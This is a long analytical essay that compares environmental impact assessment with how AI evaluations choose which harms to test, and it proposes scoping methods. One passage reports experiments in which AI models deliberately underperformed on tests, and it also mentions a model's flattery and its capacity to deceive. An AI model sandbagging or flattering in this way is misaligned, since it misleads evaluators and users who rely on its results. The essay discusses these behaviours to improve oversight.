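The reasons for leaving out an effect are especially difficult to separate when it lies at the end of a long causal chain. In a US Supreme Court case about nuclear power, residents argued that the assessment should cover the psychological harm of living with the risk of an accident. The court accepted that health can include psychological health, but ruled that harm from the mere perception of a risk was too remote from any physical change for the law to require its assessment. The same remoteness would have made the harm difficult to measure and easy for the plant's owner to dispute. An assessor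 could honestly have given any of these three reasons for leaving it out.

None of these studies isolates measurability as the cause of an omission. To do that, researchers would have to compare effects of similar importance that differ in how easy they are to measure, while the law and the developer's interests stay the same. They could try this by examining what happened after the first reliable exposure-response function for an effect was published. Publication quickly makes the effect easier to measure, and the law usually doesn't change that year. If assessments by the same agencies began to cover the effect soon afterwards, while coverage of other effects stayed flat, difficulty of measurement was probably the reason they had left it out. If they covered it only once a regulator asked for it, they had left it out for some other reason.

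## What impact assessment reveals about AI evaluation, and where the comparison fails

An environmental assessor studying a factory's effect on a river estimates how much pollution will rise. The assessor does not measure the harms that people downstream care about, such as falling ill, losing a place to swim or having no safe water for their crops. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls the measured quantity an "impact" and argues that people construct it. The pollution is real, but someone chose to measure it and could have chosen something else.

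On this account, a harm becomes an impact only when those running a project and those judging it agree on a category that both can act on. An impact is therefore much like an indicator that the parties have also agreed to hold each other to. An impact can drift from the harm because it must be comparable across projects, while harm depends on people's circumstances. The people who suffer most also tend to have the least say in choosing the impact.

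Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which Facebook and a consulting firm carried out in 2018. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors worked from lists of recognised rights. Under the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment mentioned genocide only twice and did not mention the refugee crisis. Even so, it helped persuade Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, so a measure distant from the harm can still do some good.

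Assessors can't easily tell when they have missed a harm, because the assessment is their means of finding harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when developers, regulators, researchers and affected people agree that the list of harms is adequate, under a body that can demand changes. But they could all agree on an incomplete list. The Myanmar example is convincing because other sources provided plenty of evidence about the refugees, whereas little separate evidence exists about lost skill or dependence on chatbots. The argument rests on a history of impact assessment and two detailed cases, which show that drift happens but not how often.

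This argument and the record of environmental and health assessment suggest five questions to ask about an AI evaluation.

### Does the evaluation stop at the model when the harm arises in use?

Some Canadian developers have treated a mine and its highway as separate projects. Similarly, AI evaluators can assess a model without considering who uses it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected three leading models' answers to questions about health and money. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for a person with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone isolated, chronically ill and heavily in debt, the rating of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, it stayed level or rose slightly.

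An evaluator might try to fix this by writing prompts in which users describe their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts to each prompt. They chose either facts that professionals considered relevant to safety or facts that ordinary users said they were likely to mention. Neither approach fully closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers didn't check the AI model's ratings against human experts on a large scale.

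Evaluators should test the version of an AI system that people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that giving a model access to search changes its output, and many benchmark results come from models tested without the rest of the product. Testing only the model is sometimes enough, and would probably have caught the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

### Does each model's share of the harm look too small to matter?

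Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the tools people already have. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this approach generally sensible and note that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. The main argument for it, given in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), is that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get.

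The argument is weaker when the baseline moves. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline. Suppose every developer accepts a release if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models already available. After 15 such releases:

total risk = 1.05^15 ≈ 2.08 times the original

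The risk has doubled even though nobody has broken the rule. Environmental assessors often leave out cumulative effects like this one. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without working at their mine, though courts in some places would hold all the owners liable.

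Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides which capabilities to track by comparing a model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed. The baseline for safeguards can move. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. To judge the effect on overall risk, OpenAI would need to know how capable and how well protected the other model is, and it may not have that information.

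Comparing a model with its competitors makes most sense when the concern is a criminal who could easily switch to one of them, and much less sense for bad health advice or emotional dependence, because those harms grow with the number of people exposed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say which kind of baseline they are using.

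### Does the developer set its own scope?

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework without needing anyone's permission. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks typically focus on "a narrow subset of risks that are severe and irreversible", so a gradual or reversible harm can be excluded before anyone has estimated its size.

Metcalf and colleagues warn that a company that assesses its own project may end up deciding for itself what the law requires. It could then treat the assessment as a formality and report that it had assessed the impacts without describing them.

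Outsiders set the scope of a well-known 2018 study of facial recognition, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. They could test the systems because these were publicly available and their errors were visible from outside. A follow-up found that the audited systems were significantly less biased than others that nobody had audited. Outside auditors usually can't inspect how a company built its system or order the company to change anything. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in finance, the environment and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account.

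### Has the indicator replaced the harm?

More accurate facial recognition reduces wrongful arrests, but it may also make people more afraid to attend a protest. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* points out that a system can do harm even when it works as its makers intended, and an error rate can't measure that harm.

A medical trial found a large gap between an indicator and the outcome it was supposed to predict. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three AI models, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and did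 worse than people who weren't assigned a model.

The models lost some accuracy because people left out symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and people then often left the right suggestion out of their answers. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict these failures, and tests with AI models playing the patients predicted them only slightly better. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old. Newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

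The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues mostly avoids this fault, because it measured whether novices could carry out biological work rather than answer questions about it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used on-screen tests and found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial found no significant difference in how many people finished with and without AI. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the tasks were different and a larger share of the AI users reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Still, the test that was easier to run made AI look more dangerous in biology, whereas in medicine it made AI look safer. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a convenient indicator by assuming that it always understates the risk.

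### Does "no evidence" become "no significant risk"?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts. The chance that it passes a test of 300 prompts without a single failure is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. For a product that answers millions of questions a day, a failure rate of 1% rather than 0.1% would mean thousands more failures a day.

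*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that no model crossed its "yellow lines" for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, "indicating manageable risk levels" under current conditions. It also calls its suggested thresholds preliminary and says that fixed tests can't capture the cumulative effect of AI assistance over long periods. Given those caveats, the results show only that the models stayed below these thresholds on these tests, which is much weaker than showing that the risks are manageable.

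Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Williams and colleagues describe how it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold for them. Hong and colleagues are careful in a different way, giving a range for their main result, from AI users being a quarter as likely to finish to 2.6 times as likely. A null result is good evidence only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

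### Signs in a system card

| Fault | What a reader might find |
|---|---|
| The evaluation stops at the model | Results for isolated prompts, with no account of the users or of the product's search, memory and other tools |
| Each share looks small | "No meaningful increase over existing models", with a baseline that changes from one card to the next |
| The developer sets the scope | No list of rejected risks, and outside testers who work only on topics the developer picked |
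| The indicator has replaced the harm | A heading that names a harm to people, above a score for replies |
| No evidence becomes no risk | "Low risk", without the number of trials or the smallest effect the test could have detected |

These signs are reasons to ask the developer for more information. They don't prove a fault, because the developer may have done the missing work without publishing it.

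### What a road project has and a model lacks

A road has a location, so assessors can find out who lives nearby. But other companies adapt general-purpose AI models and build them into their own products, often for purposes the original developer didn't plan. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list these dependencies, or to record who is responsible where one company's system connects to another's. Even a developer that wants to consult the people affected may therefore not know whom to invite.

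Another difference is that a government must approve or reject a road by a set date, whereas developers keep changing their models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or method of release. If changes come every few weeks, evaluators will be under constant pressure to choose tests they can repeat quickly, which makes narrow scoping more likely.

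The legal difference probably matters more. Environmental assessment often includes a duty to consult and a right to challenge the result in court, and it usually separates the company that wants to build from the authority that decides. Most AI evaluation has no such separation, which makes it more like a company's assessment of its own human rights record. New laws in Europe and some American states narrow the difference, but developers still do much of the work of identifying risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI risk management, on its present path, will suit how large companies work and will not reduce harm enough. Courts are only a partial remedy, since fear of legal challenges led British planners to demand the standard topics and not the unusual ones.

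Unlike the rivers that environmental assessors sample, AI models can also distort their own test results. Experiments have found models deliberately underperforming on tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar comparison in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, noting that in fields with mature risk assessment, the system under study can't subvert the assessment. So even when evaluators have chosen the right harms to measure, a reassuring result is weaker evidence about a capable model than about a river.

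### What AI evaluators can do that road assessors can't

AI evaluators can often test later for a harm they left out, because developers can keep old versions of a model and run new tests on them cheaply. An impact assessor who forgets to count the bats before construction starts can't get that count afterwards. AI evaluators can also score old answers in a new way, as Kempermann and colleagues did with their user profiles. And removing a motorway is harder than withdrawing a bad version of a model, which OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days.

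AI researchers can also make better comparisons than environmental assessors, who have to imagine what would happen without a project because governments don't assign projects such as motorways to towns at random. Researchers can give an AI model to some people at random and withhold it from others, as in the medical and biology trials. Random assignment works well for measuring effects on individuals. It would miss a harm such as worse public debate, because that would also affect the people without the model, and the two groups would look the same.

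Usage logs give AI developers evidence that road builders have never had. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". But ease of measurement also affected the scope of this study, because the researchers chose a form of disempowerment that was "tractable to investigate". By their definition, losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Much of the deskilling that worries critics would fall outside the study, however many conversations it included.

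These technical advantages make scoping mistakes in AI much easier to repair, but mainly for the developer. People who live beside a road can count the lorries themselves. Outside researchers can rerun a public benchmark, but they need the developer's permission to use the logs to find out how many people talk to a chatbot for three hours every night.

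## Methods for setting scope before choosing tests

Evaluators can avoid some of these faults by deciding which harms matter before they look at the available tests. The order matters because existing measures are concentrated on a few principles. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against eleven ethical principles. Fairness alone accounted for 46% of them, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90%. Dignity, autonomy and five other principles shared the rest. An evaluator who drew up a list of harms from these measures would probably reproduce the imbalance.

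A procedure that puts the harms first has five steps, which draw on environmental assessment, safety engineering and AI risk management:

1. List the harms the system could cause.
2. Rank them by severity, reach, duration and reversibility, before asking which of them anyone can measure.
3. Record a decision for every harm: test it, judge it by other evidence, or scope it out with a reason.
4. Have someone other than the developer review the scope.
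5. State what would reopen the scope.

### Listing the harms

A checklist is the quickest way to start. IEMA's *Effective Scoping of Human Health in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2022), a guide from a professional body for assessors in the UK and Ireland, has a starting list of 21 influences on health. The list includes air quality and noise, but also diet, housing, jobs, community identity and social participation. An assessor who works through all 21 at least has to think about isolation, which the transport models left out.

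There are also several checklists of AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists take a long time to develop and can look complete when no data show that they are. The British practitioners Snell and Cowell studied had a standard list of about ten topics, which became the limit of what they assessed.

A matrix forces assessors to consider combinations. In 1971 Luna Leopold and colleagues at the US Geological Survey published one that pairs each of 100 actions, such as blasting, with each of 88 features of the environment, such as soil. Assessors go through the 8,800 cells, mark those where the action could affect the feature, and score the magnitude and importance of each effect from 1 to 10.

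In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) made a much smaller table for a public demo of a text-to-image model. The table's rows are hazards (conditions that could lead to harm), and its columns are things people could lose.

| Hazard | Creativity | Diversity | Accessibility | Efficiency | Quality | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image does not match the prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
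| The system cannot generate an image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The image is unsafe, such as adult content | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Fourteen of the 18 cells are marked yes, so the table does little to separate important combinations from minor ones. It also has no column for harm to a person whose likeness appears in an unsafe image, and filling in a matrix will not reveal a missing row or column. The researchers drew the losses from interviews and a workshop with people who develop these models and artists who use them, and both groups named things they themselves valued.

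A causal pathway diagram, which health assessors often use, traces how a project could lead to a harm. The IEMA guide describes one for noise:

more noise → high blood pressure → heart disease

more noise → disturbed sleep → poorer mental health

Each arrow is a claim that someone can dispute. Not everyone who hears the noise will develop high blood pressure, and diet, exercise and smoking also affect the heart. But assessors can draw the diagram without a number for every arrow, so they can include harms that nobody has quantified. An evaluator could draw a similar one for a chatbot:

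warm, attentive replies → long conversations every night → fewer evenings with friends → loneliness

The diagram also shows how far an indicator is from the harm. OpenAI's test of emotional reliance scores the model's replies, which are three uncertain links away from loneliness.

With a little imagination, though, someone can draw a chain from almost any product to almost any harm. Simple chains also leave out effects that feed back into their causes. Ziosi and colleagues note this weakness in the "fishbone" diagram, which works backwards from an event to its causes and is poorly suited to risks such as competition between developers.

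In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers look for ways a system could depart from its purpose by applying guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the system should do. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adds "reverse". Suppose a tutoring assistant should explain a fraction problem well enough for the student to solve the next one alone. Under "no", the assistant might give the answer without an explanation. Under "more", it might explain so much that the student never has to try, and under "reverse", it might leave the student less able than before. An evaluator who spent an afternoon on this exercise would have found the harm that Liu and colleagues later tested.

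HAZOP works less well for a general-purpose model, because the model has no single purpose to depart from. It can also miss harms from a system that does exactly what its designers wanted. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by having assessors consider harm from competence as well as from incompetence. For example, a chatbot that is very good at persuasion may be more dangerous than one that is bad at it.

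Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks at how people and machines control each other. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to do it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each unsafe case might happen.

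Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three stages of the text-to-image system and found 47 unsafe actions: 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the models and 9 in an artist's use of the product. Many did not involve a faulty model. In one scenario, a safety team with too many reviews sends its filtering requirements late, so the product team goes ahead with old filters and harmful material gets into the training data. Testing the model with prompts might reveal some of the effects, but it would not reveal the cause.

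Before the GPT-4o update, a similar diagram could have shown OpenAI that thumbs-up clicks fed both the training and the user trial.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that breaks a system into parts and considers how each could fail. STPA is better suited to harms that come from interactions between parts, but it takes more work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the number of items analysts must write and maintain can grow exponentially. STPA also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a hospital alarm much better than a gradual change in public debate that nobody controls.

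All of these methods depend on what the participants think of, which is the main reason to consult people the system could affect. In San Francisco, the tenants knew about evictions that the planners had ignored. IEMA suggests asking public health officials which influences on health and which groups a project might affect, and asking communities early what worries them. Many AI frameworks recommend similar consultation, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for doing it systematically are limited or little used.

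Consultation also has limits, because people can't report harms they haven't noticed, and users may not notice subtle persuasion or a slow loss of skill. A developer with only a few days could reasonably start with a checklist, draw pathways for the harms that build up slowly, and show the result to some users and non-users before finalizing the list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is probably worth the extra effort when a product has many parts or several teams share responsibility for it.

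### Ranking before measuring

Evaluators can't test for 60 harms in detail, so they have to rank them. Severity is how badly a harm affects one person, reach is how many people it affects, and duration is how long it lasts. These three multiply:

total harm = severity per person per year × number of people × years

Evaluators will rarely know any of these precisely, but they can often get within a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for this reason. Their severity scale has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic losses and environmental damage. If each band is ten times the previous one, adding the band numbers amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities.

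Ordinary scores from 1 to 5 don't have this property, and the ranking can depend on how the evaluator uses them. The scores in this table are invented.

| Harm | Severity | Reach | Duration | Irreversibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal errors affecting a few people | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 125 |
| Moderate loss of skill among millions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 180 |

The fatal errors rank first if the evaluator adds the scores, but the loss of skill ranks first if they are multiplied. Critics object that ranking hides value judgements behind numbers, and they would be right here, because the choice between adding and multiplying determines how a few deaths compare with a smaller harm to millions, and a reader who saw only the final order wouldn't know that anyone had made that choice.

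Evaluators who refuse to rank harms still implicitly rank them when they choose their tests, and that ranking is even harder to see. A better response is to publish the separate scores for each harm and try several ways of combining them. Harms that stay near the top under every method have a strong claim to be in scope. If a harm's rank depends on the method, the evaluator can say so and let others argue about it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon similarly argue for listing losses explicitly, because it leaves omissions "visible and open to challenge".

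Reversibility overlaps with duration, since a harm that nobody can undo usually lasts longer, but it needs a separate score because it affects when a test is useful. A developer can learn from reversible harms after release and correct its mistakes, but it has to find irreversible ones before release. OpenAI's criteria exclude a harm from its main list if it is both slow and reparable, whereas a ranking would keep it on the list in a lower position.

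Estimating likelihood requires care because it can favor harms that are easy to measure. Evidence that a harm is likely often comes from measuring it, so a harm that nobody has studied can look unlikely because it has no data. Evaluators can guard against this by first ranking harms by size, then estimating the likelihood of each as a range.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues break a scenario into steps:

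chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance the misuse causes harm

If these chances were 50%, 10% and 2%, the result would be 0.1%. Someone who disagrees can say which figure is wrong. However, the calculation covers only one route to the harm, so it can go wrong by leaving out other possibilities, as did the palm-print calculation that Tribe criticised.

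Assessors often disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues have them estimate separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates are far apart, and then revise their estimates. The highest revised estimate goes into the result. This guards against underestimating a risk, but a larger team will tend to produce higher figures because it has more estimates. Reporting the whole range would avoid that problem.

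Their summary also takes the highest risk level in each area instead of adding the risks. This stops several trivial risks from diluting a serious one, but it makes ten moderate risks look no worse than one. The summary therefore handles cumulative effects poorly, although a separate table in their workbook counts how many scenarios fall at each level.

### Recording a decision for every harm

For each harm on the list, an evaluator needs to decide whether to test for it, judge it by other evidence, or leave it out of scope. Without the second option, any harm that no test can capture would have to be left out. Other evidence could include surveys, incident reports, trials of similar products and expert opinion. Singh and colleagues found that environmental assessors already rely heavily on professional judgement.

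In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is updating, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the importance of risks before ease of measurement, at least on paper. Organisations first list the risks in a stage called Map. According to NIST's *Measure*, they should then choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks", and properly document the risks "that will not – or cannot – be measured". In its companion profile for generative AI, which myctrl.tools' *Measure 1* reproduces, NIST also tells organisations to track risks they can't measure.

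If a developer could measure a risk but chooses not to, it should say what the test would cost and why it spent the money elsewhere. If nobody can measure the risk, the developer should say whether the obstacle is a missing definition, a missing method or a lack of time. A funder or regulator who wanted the gap filled would then know what to pay for.

This rule takes little effort to follow, and it corrects misreporting, the larger of the two errors in the naval search example. But documenting a risk doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A developer could list 20 unmeasured risks in an appendix, release the model and still say it had followed NIST's advice. It would help if each entry also had to state a conclusion, such as "probably small, but we have little evidence beyond three months".

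IEMA gives more detailed rules for deciding whether to scope an effect on health in or out. Assessors ask up to four questions about each influence on health:

1. Is there a plausible chain from the project to people's health, and is the effect probable given what the project will actually do? If not, scope it out.
2. Is the expected change important to public health priorities, or is a possible harm contentious or unclear? If neither, scope it out.
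3. For a harm, has the developer committed to measures that would prevent a significant effect and reduce any smaller ones as far as is proportionate? If so, scope it out.
4. For a benefit, has the developer already committed to making the most of it, with no significant effect left to discuss? If so, scope it out.

Assessors have to give a brief reason for everything they leave out of scope, even if they leave out health entirely. None of the questions is about whether anyone can measure the effect, and an unclear harm is more likely to stay in scope than to be left out. IEMA accepts that science won't cover every causal relationship, and lets assessors rely on consensus and professional judgement where it doesn't.

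AI evaluators could use most of this, but the second and third questions would cause problems. Public health officials can tell an assessor their priorities, but most chatbot harms have no comparable authority. A new harm may also be missing from everyone's priorities. The third question lets a developer exclude a harm from the assessment by promising a remedy. IEMA asks for high confidence that the remedy will work, but environmental assessors have often assumed that remedies will work without showing it. A chatbot developer shouldn't be able to exclude dependence just by saying it trains the model to recommend seeing friends.

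A developer can also leave an effect out of scope when another set of rules, such as workplace safety, already covers it. IEMA tells assessors to watch for gaps between the rules. Workplace regulation may protect a large construction workforce on the site but not the nearby town when the workers go there in the evening. AI products have similar gaps. A company that builds a tutoring app may assume that the model's developer tested for loss of skill, while the developer assumes the app company will do it.

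IEMA warns assessors against scoping in a great many effects just to avoid a legal challenge, and wants them to use the precautionary principle sparingly. Its aim is to limit how many effects get a full assessment, not how many get a decision. At ten minutes each, decisions on 60 harms would take ten hours, far less time than a serious test. Readers can still miss an important entry among 60, so the record should follow the ranking, with the harms that the evaluator scoped out at the end.

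Rismani, Dobbe and Moon are stricter and advise listing no more than ten losses. This limit keeps the later steps of STPA manageable, but it encourages analysts to merge harms that need different tests. If "loss of well-being" covered both suicide and dependence on a chatbot, a good test for suicide risk could make it look as if the evaluation covered dependence too.

### Review by someone other than the developer

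A developer that lists and ranks the risks itself and decides which to leave out can follow every step above and still reach a convenient answer. Even under the EU Code, developers decide which additional risks are systemic. Under NIST's framework, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure*, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both. An internal expert can catch mistakes but still works for the company that wants to release the model.

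The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA, 2025), established by Dutch law, has been an independent advisory body of experts since 1987. Laeven (2012), in *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*, explains that the commission can advise on the scope of an assessment before anyone carries it out, and can later review the finished report. Its secretariat assembles a group of experts for each case and can use a database to find them. The commission's advice is not binding.

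Setting the scope before the work begins is useful because changing it later is much harder. The NCEA's *Advisory report on scoping guidelines* gives an example. When the Dutch government started drafting a radioactive waste programme to run until 2035, the responsible minister asked the NCEA for guidance before anyone wrote the environmental report. The NCEA can also review that report and check whether it covers what it was supposed to.

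NCEA's *Types of advisory report* explains that, under a simplified procedure for some permits, Dutch authorities can choose whether to ask for advice on scope. Figures in NCEA's *Annual report 2023* show that 225 of the 411 pieces of advice it gave in the Netherlands from 2021 to 2023 were not mandatory. This suggests that authorities find the advice useful, though the figures don't separate advice on scope from reviews of finished reports.

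Authorities are less keen to seek advice when they have to pay for it. They have had to pay since mid-2014, and NCEA's *Annual report 2015* records about 25% fewer reports than the year before, partly because the law also required advice less often. The number for municipalities fell again in 2018, from 102 to 68, and NCEA's *Fewer advisory reports* cites a consultancy's finding that high fees had deterred many of them. If AI developers had to pay for each review, the smaller ones might avoid it for the same reason. A levy on all large developers would remove that incentive.

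The number of requests measures demand for the commission's advice, not whether the advice changes what assessors study. The NCEA itself describes the conclusions of an independent evaluation as "very positive", but that evaluation covered the commission's international work. A direct test would compare draft scopes with final ones and count how many of the commission's additions the assessors later examined.

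An AI version would avoid a common problem with outside audits. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that internal auditors lack independence, while external auditors struggle to get the access that internal auditors have. A reviewer needs much less access to judge a list of harms than to test a model. The developer would have to share its ranking, reasons and product plans, but not the model itself.

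But independent experts can share the field's blind spots, so they also need to hear from other people. In 2018, the Dutch commission took public submissions into account in more than 60% of its advisory reports.

### What would reopen the scope

A scope can become outdated within months. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found a type of scenario that STPA doesn't normally consider, in which a company retrains a model or people find new uses for it, and the existing safeguards no longer cover its abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend specifying which events should trigger a new assessment, such as a major update, the discovery of a new way to exploit the model, or a scheduled date. They also recommend making one person responsible for starting it.

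They also suggest monitoring indicators, so that a sudden rise in a model's ability to deceive, for example, would lead to a new assessment. This works only for risks that someone already measures. For other risks, evaluators need triggers that don't depend on a test score: a cluster of similar complaints, a new study, a new feature such as voice or memory, or a new group of users. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand that expert testers' unease would reopen the scope, it would have had to consider sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update.

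Triggers need to be specific enough for people to check, such as "if more than 5% of users are under 18" rather than "if circumstances change", which doesn't commit a developer to anything. Evaluators should also set a date for reconsidering each harm they couldn't measure, because a method may have appeared by then.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between setting objectives early and revising them as evidence arrives, which is worse for AI because models change so often. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can't redo the whole procedure each time. It can instead reconsider only the harms that an update could affect, which pathway diagrams help identify. For example, a new voice mode might lengthen conversations and so affect users' dependence on the model, but it probably wouldn't change how much the model knows about pathogens.

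Ziosi and colleagues also say that a risk register, the usual record of identified risks, should keep a history of changes and the assumptions and methods behind it. A reader could then see when a developer dropped a harm and why. OpenAI's announcement that persuasion did "not fit the criteria" would have been more informative if a register had shown which criterion persuasion failed.

### Whether structured scoping changes what gets assessed

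Results for AI are still early. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned their method into a spreadsheet that guides assessors through a list of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors imagine the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm would become possible. The researchers prioritize breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

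Experts who reviewed the method liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and records uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates. The spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. This feedback shows that experts found the approach sensible, but it doesn't show that assessors who use it find harms that others miss. The researchers acknowledge that the method takes substantial resources, depends heavily on expert judgement, and may anchor assessors on the categories it gives them.

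Recent STPA studies have a similar limitation. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to image generation and to medical systems, including one that warns of infections in premature babies. An alert from that system could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood it. They also taught their version of the method to graduate students and used the feedback to improve it. But finding 47 unsafe actions doesn't show how many the same people would have found by discussing the product for a day. The researchers also admit that analysts' values affect the results, and suggest having several different analysts compare their lists.

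The better evidence comes from impact assessment and is more about instructions than methods. The Australian planning department's requirements and the San Francisco health assessment both suggest that naming a harm at the start can change what assessors do, especially when an authority will check. These are only a few cases, and public concern may have affected the outcome in both places.

The standard list in Britain had the less welcome effect of narrowing assessments, because practitioners kept to it. A structured method can therefore change what gets assessed and also narrow it.

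A randomised trial of these methods for AI would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit 40 evaluation teams and give them all a description of the same obscure AI product from a few years ago, whose later problems the researchers know but the teams don't. Half the teams would use a structured method and half would scope the product as they normally do, all with the same amount of time. People who didn't know which method each team had used would count how many of the later problems appeared on its list of harms. They should also check which tests each team chose, because a longer list is of little use if the team runs only the tests it would have run anyway.

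## A worked example of scoping an evaluation

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose chat assistant to one million users. The figures in this example are invented, except those credited to a named study.

The developer's staff list and rank the harms before they look at any tests. They give each of the top eight a weight proportional to the total harm they expect from it, so they expect a harm with a weight of 10 to be five times as large as one with a weight of 2.

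| Harm | Weight | Easy to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies | 3 | Yes |
| Leaks of personal data | 3 | Yes |
| Instructions for self-harm | 4 | Yes |
| Help with scams | 2 | Yes |
| Copying of protected text | 2 | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | 10 | No |
| Weakened judgement | 9 | No |
| Uniformity of opinion across users | 7 | No |

If the staff test only the five easy harms, they cover five of the eight, or 62.5%. By weight they cover much less:

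(3 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 40 = 14 ÷ 40 = 35%

The staff can't simply copy their weights from a published ranking. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts scored severity from 1 to 5, and the highest average was 3.49. On this scale, a "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties and a "severe" one means up to a million deaths, so a one-point difference could mean a harm thousands of times larger. The ratings also cover AI as a whole, not one product.

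Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on a kind of harm that was easy to quantify, such as financial loss, so weights can reflect the very bias they are supposed to correct.

### Expert estimates of uniformity of opinion

If a million people consult the same assistant about politics, their opinions may become more alike. No single conversation would show this, and a trial of a few weeks would probably be too short to detect it. The developer can still ask experts for estimates, using a method that limits the usual faults of committees.

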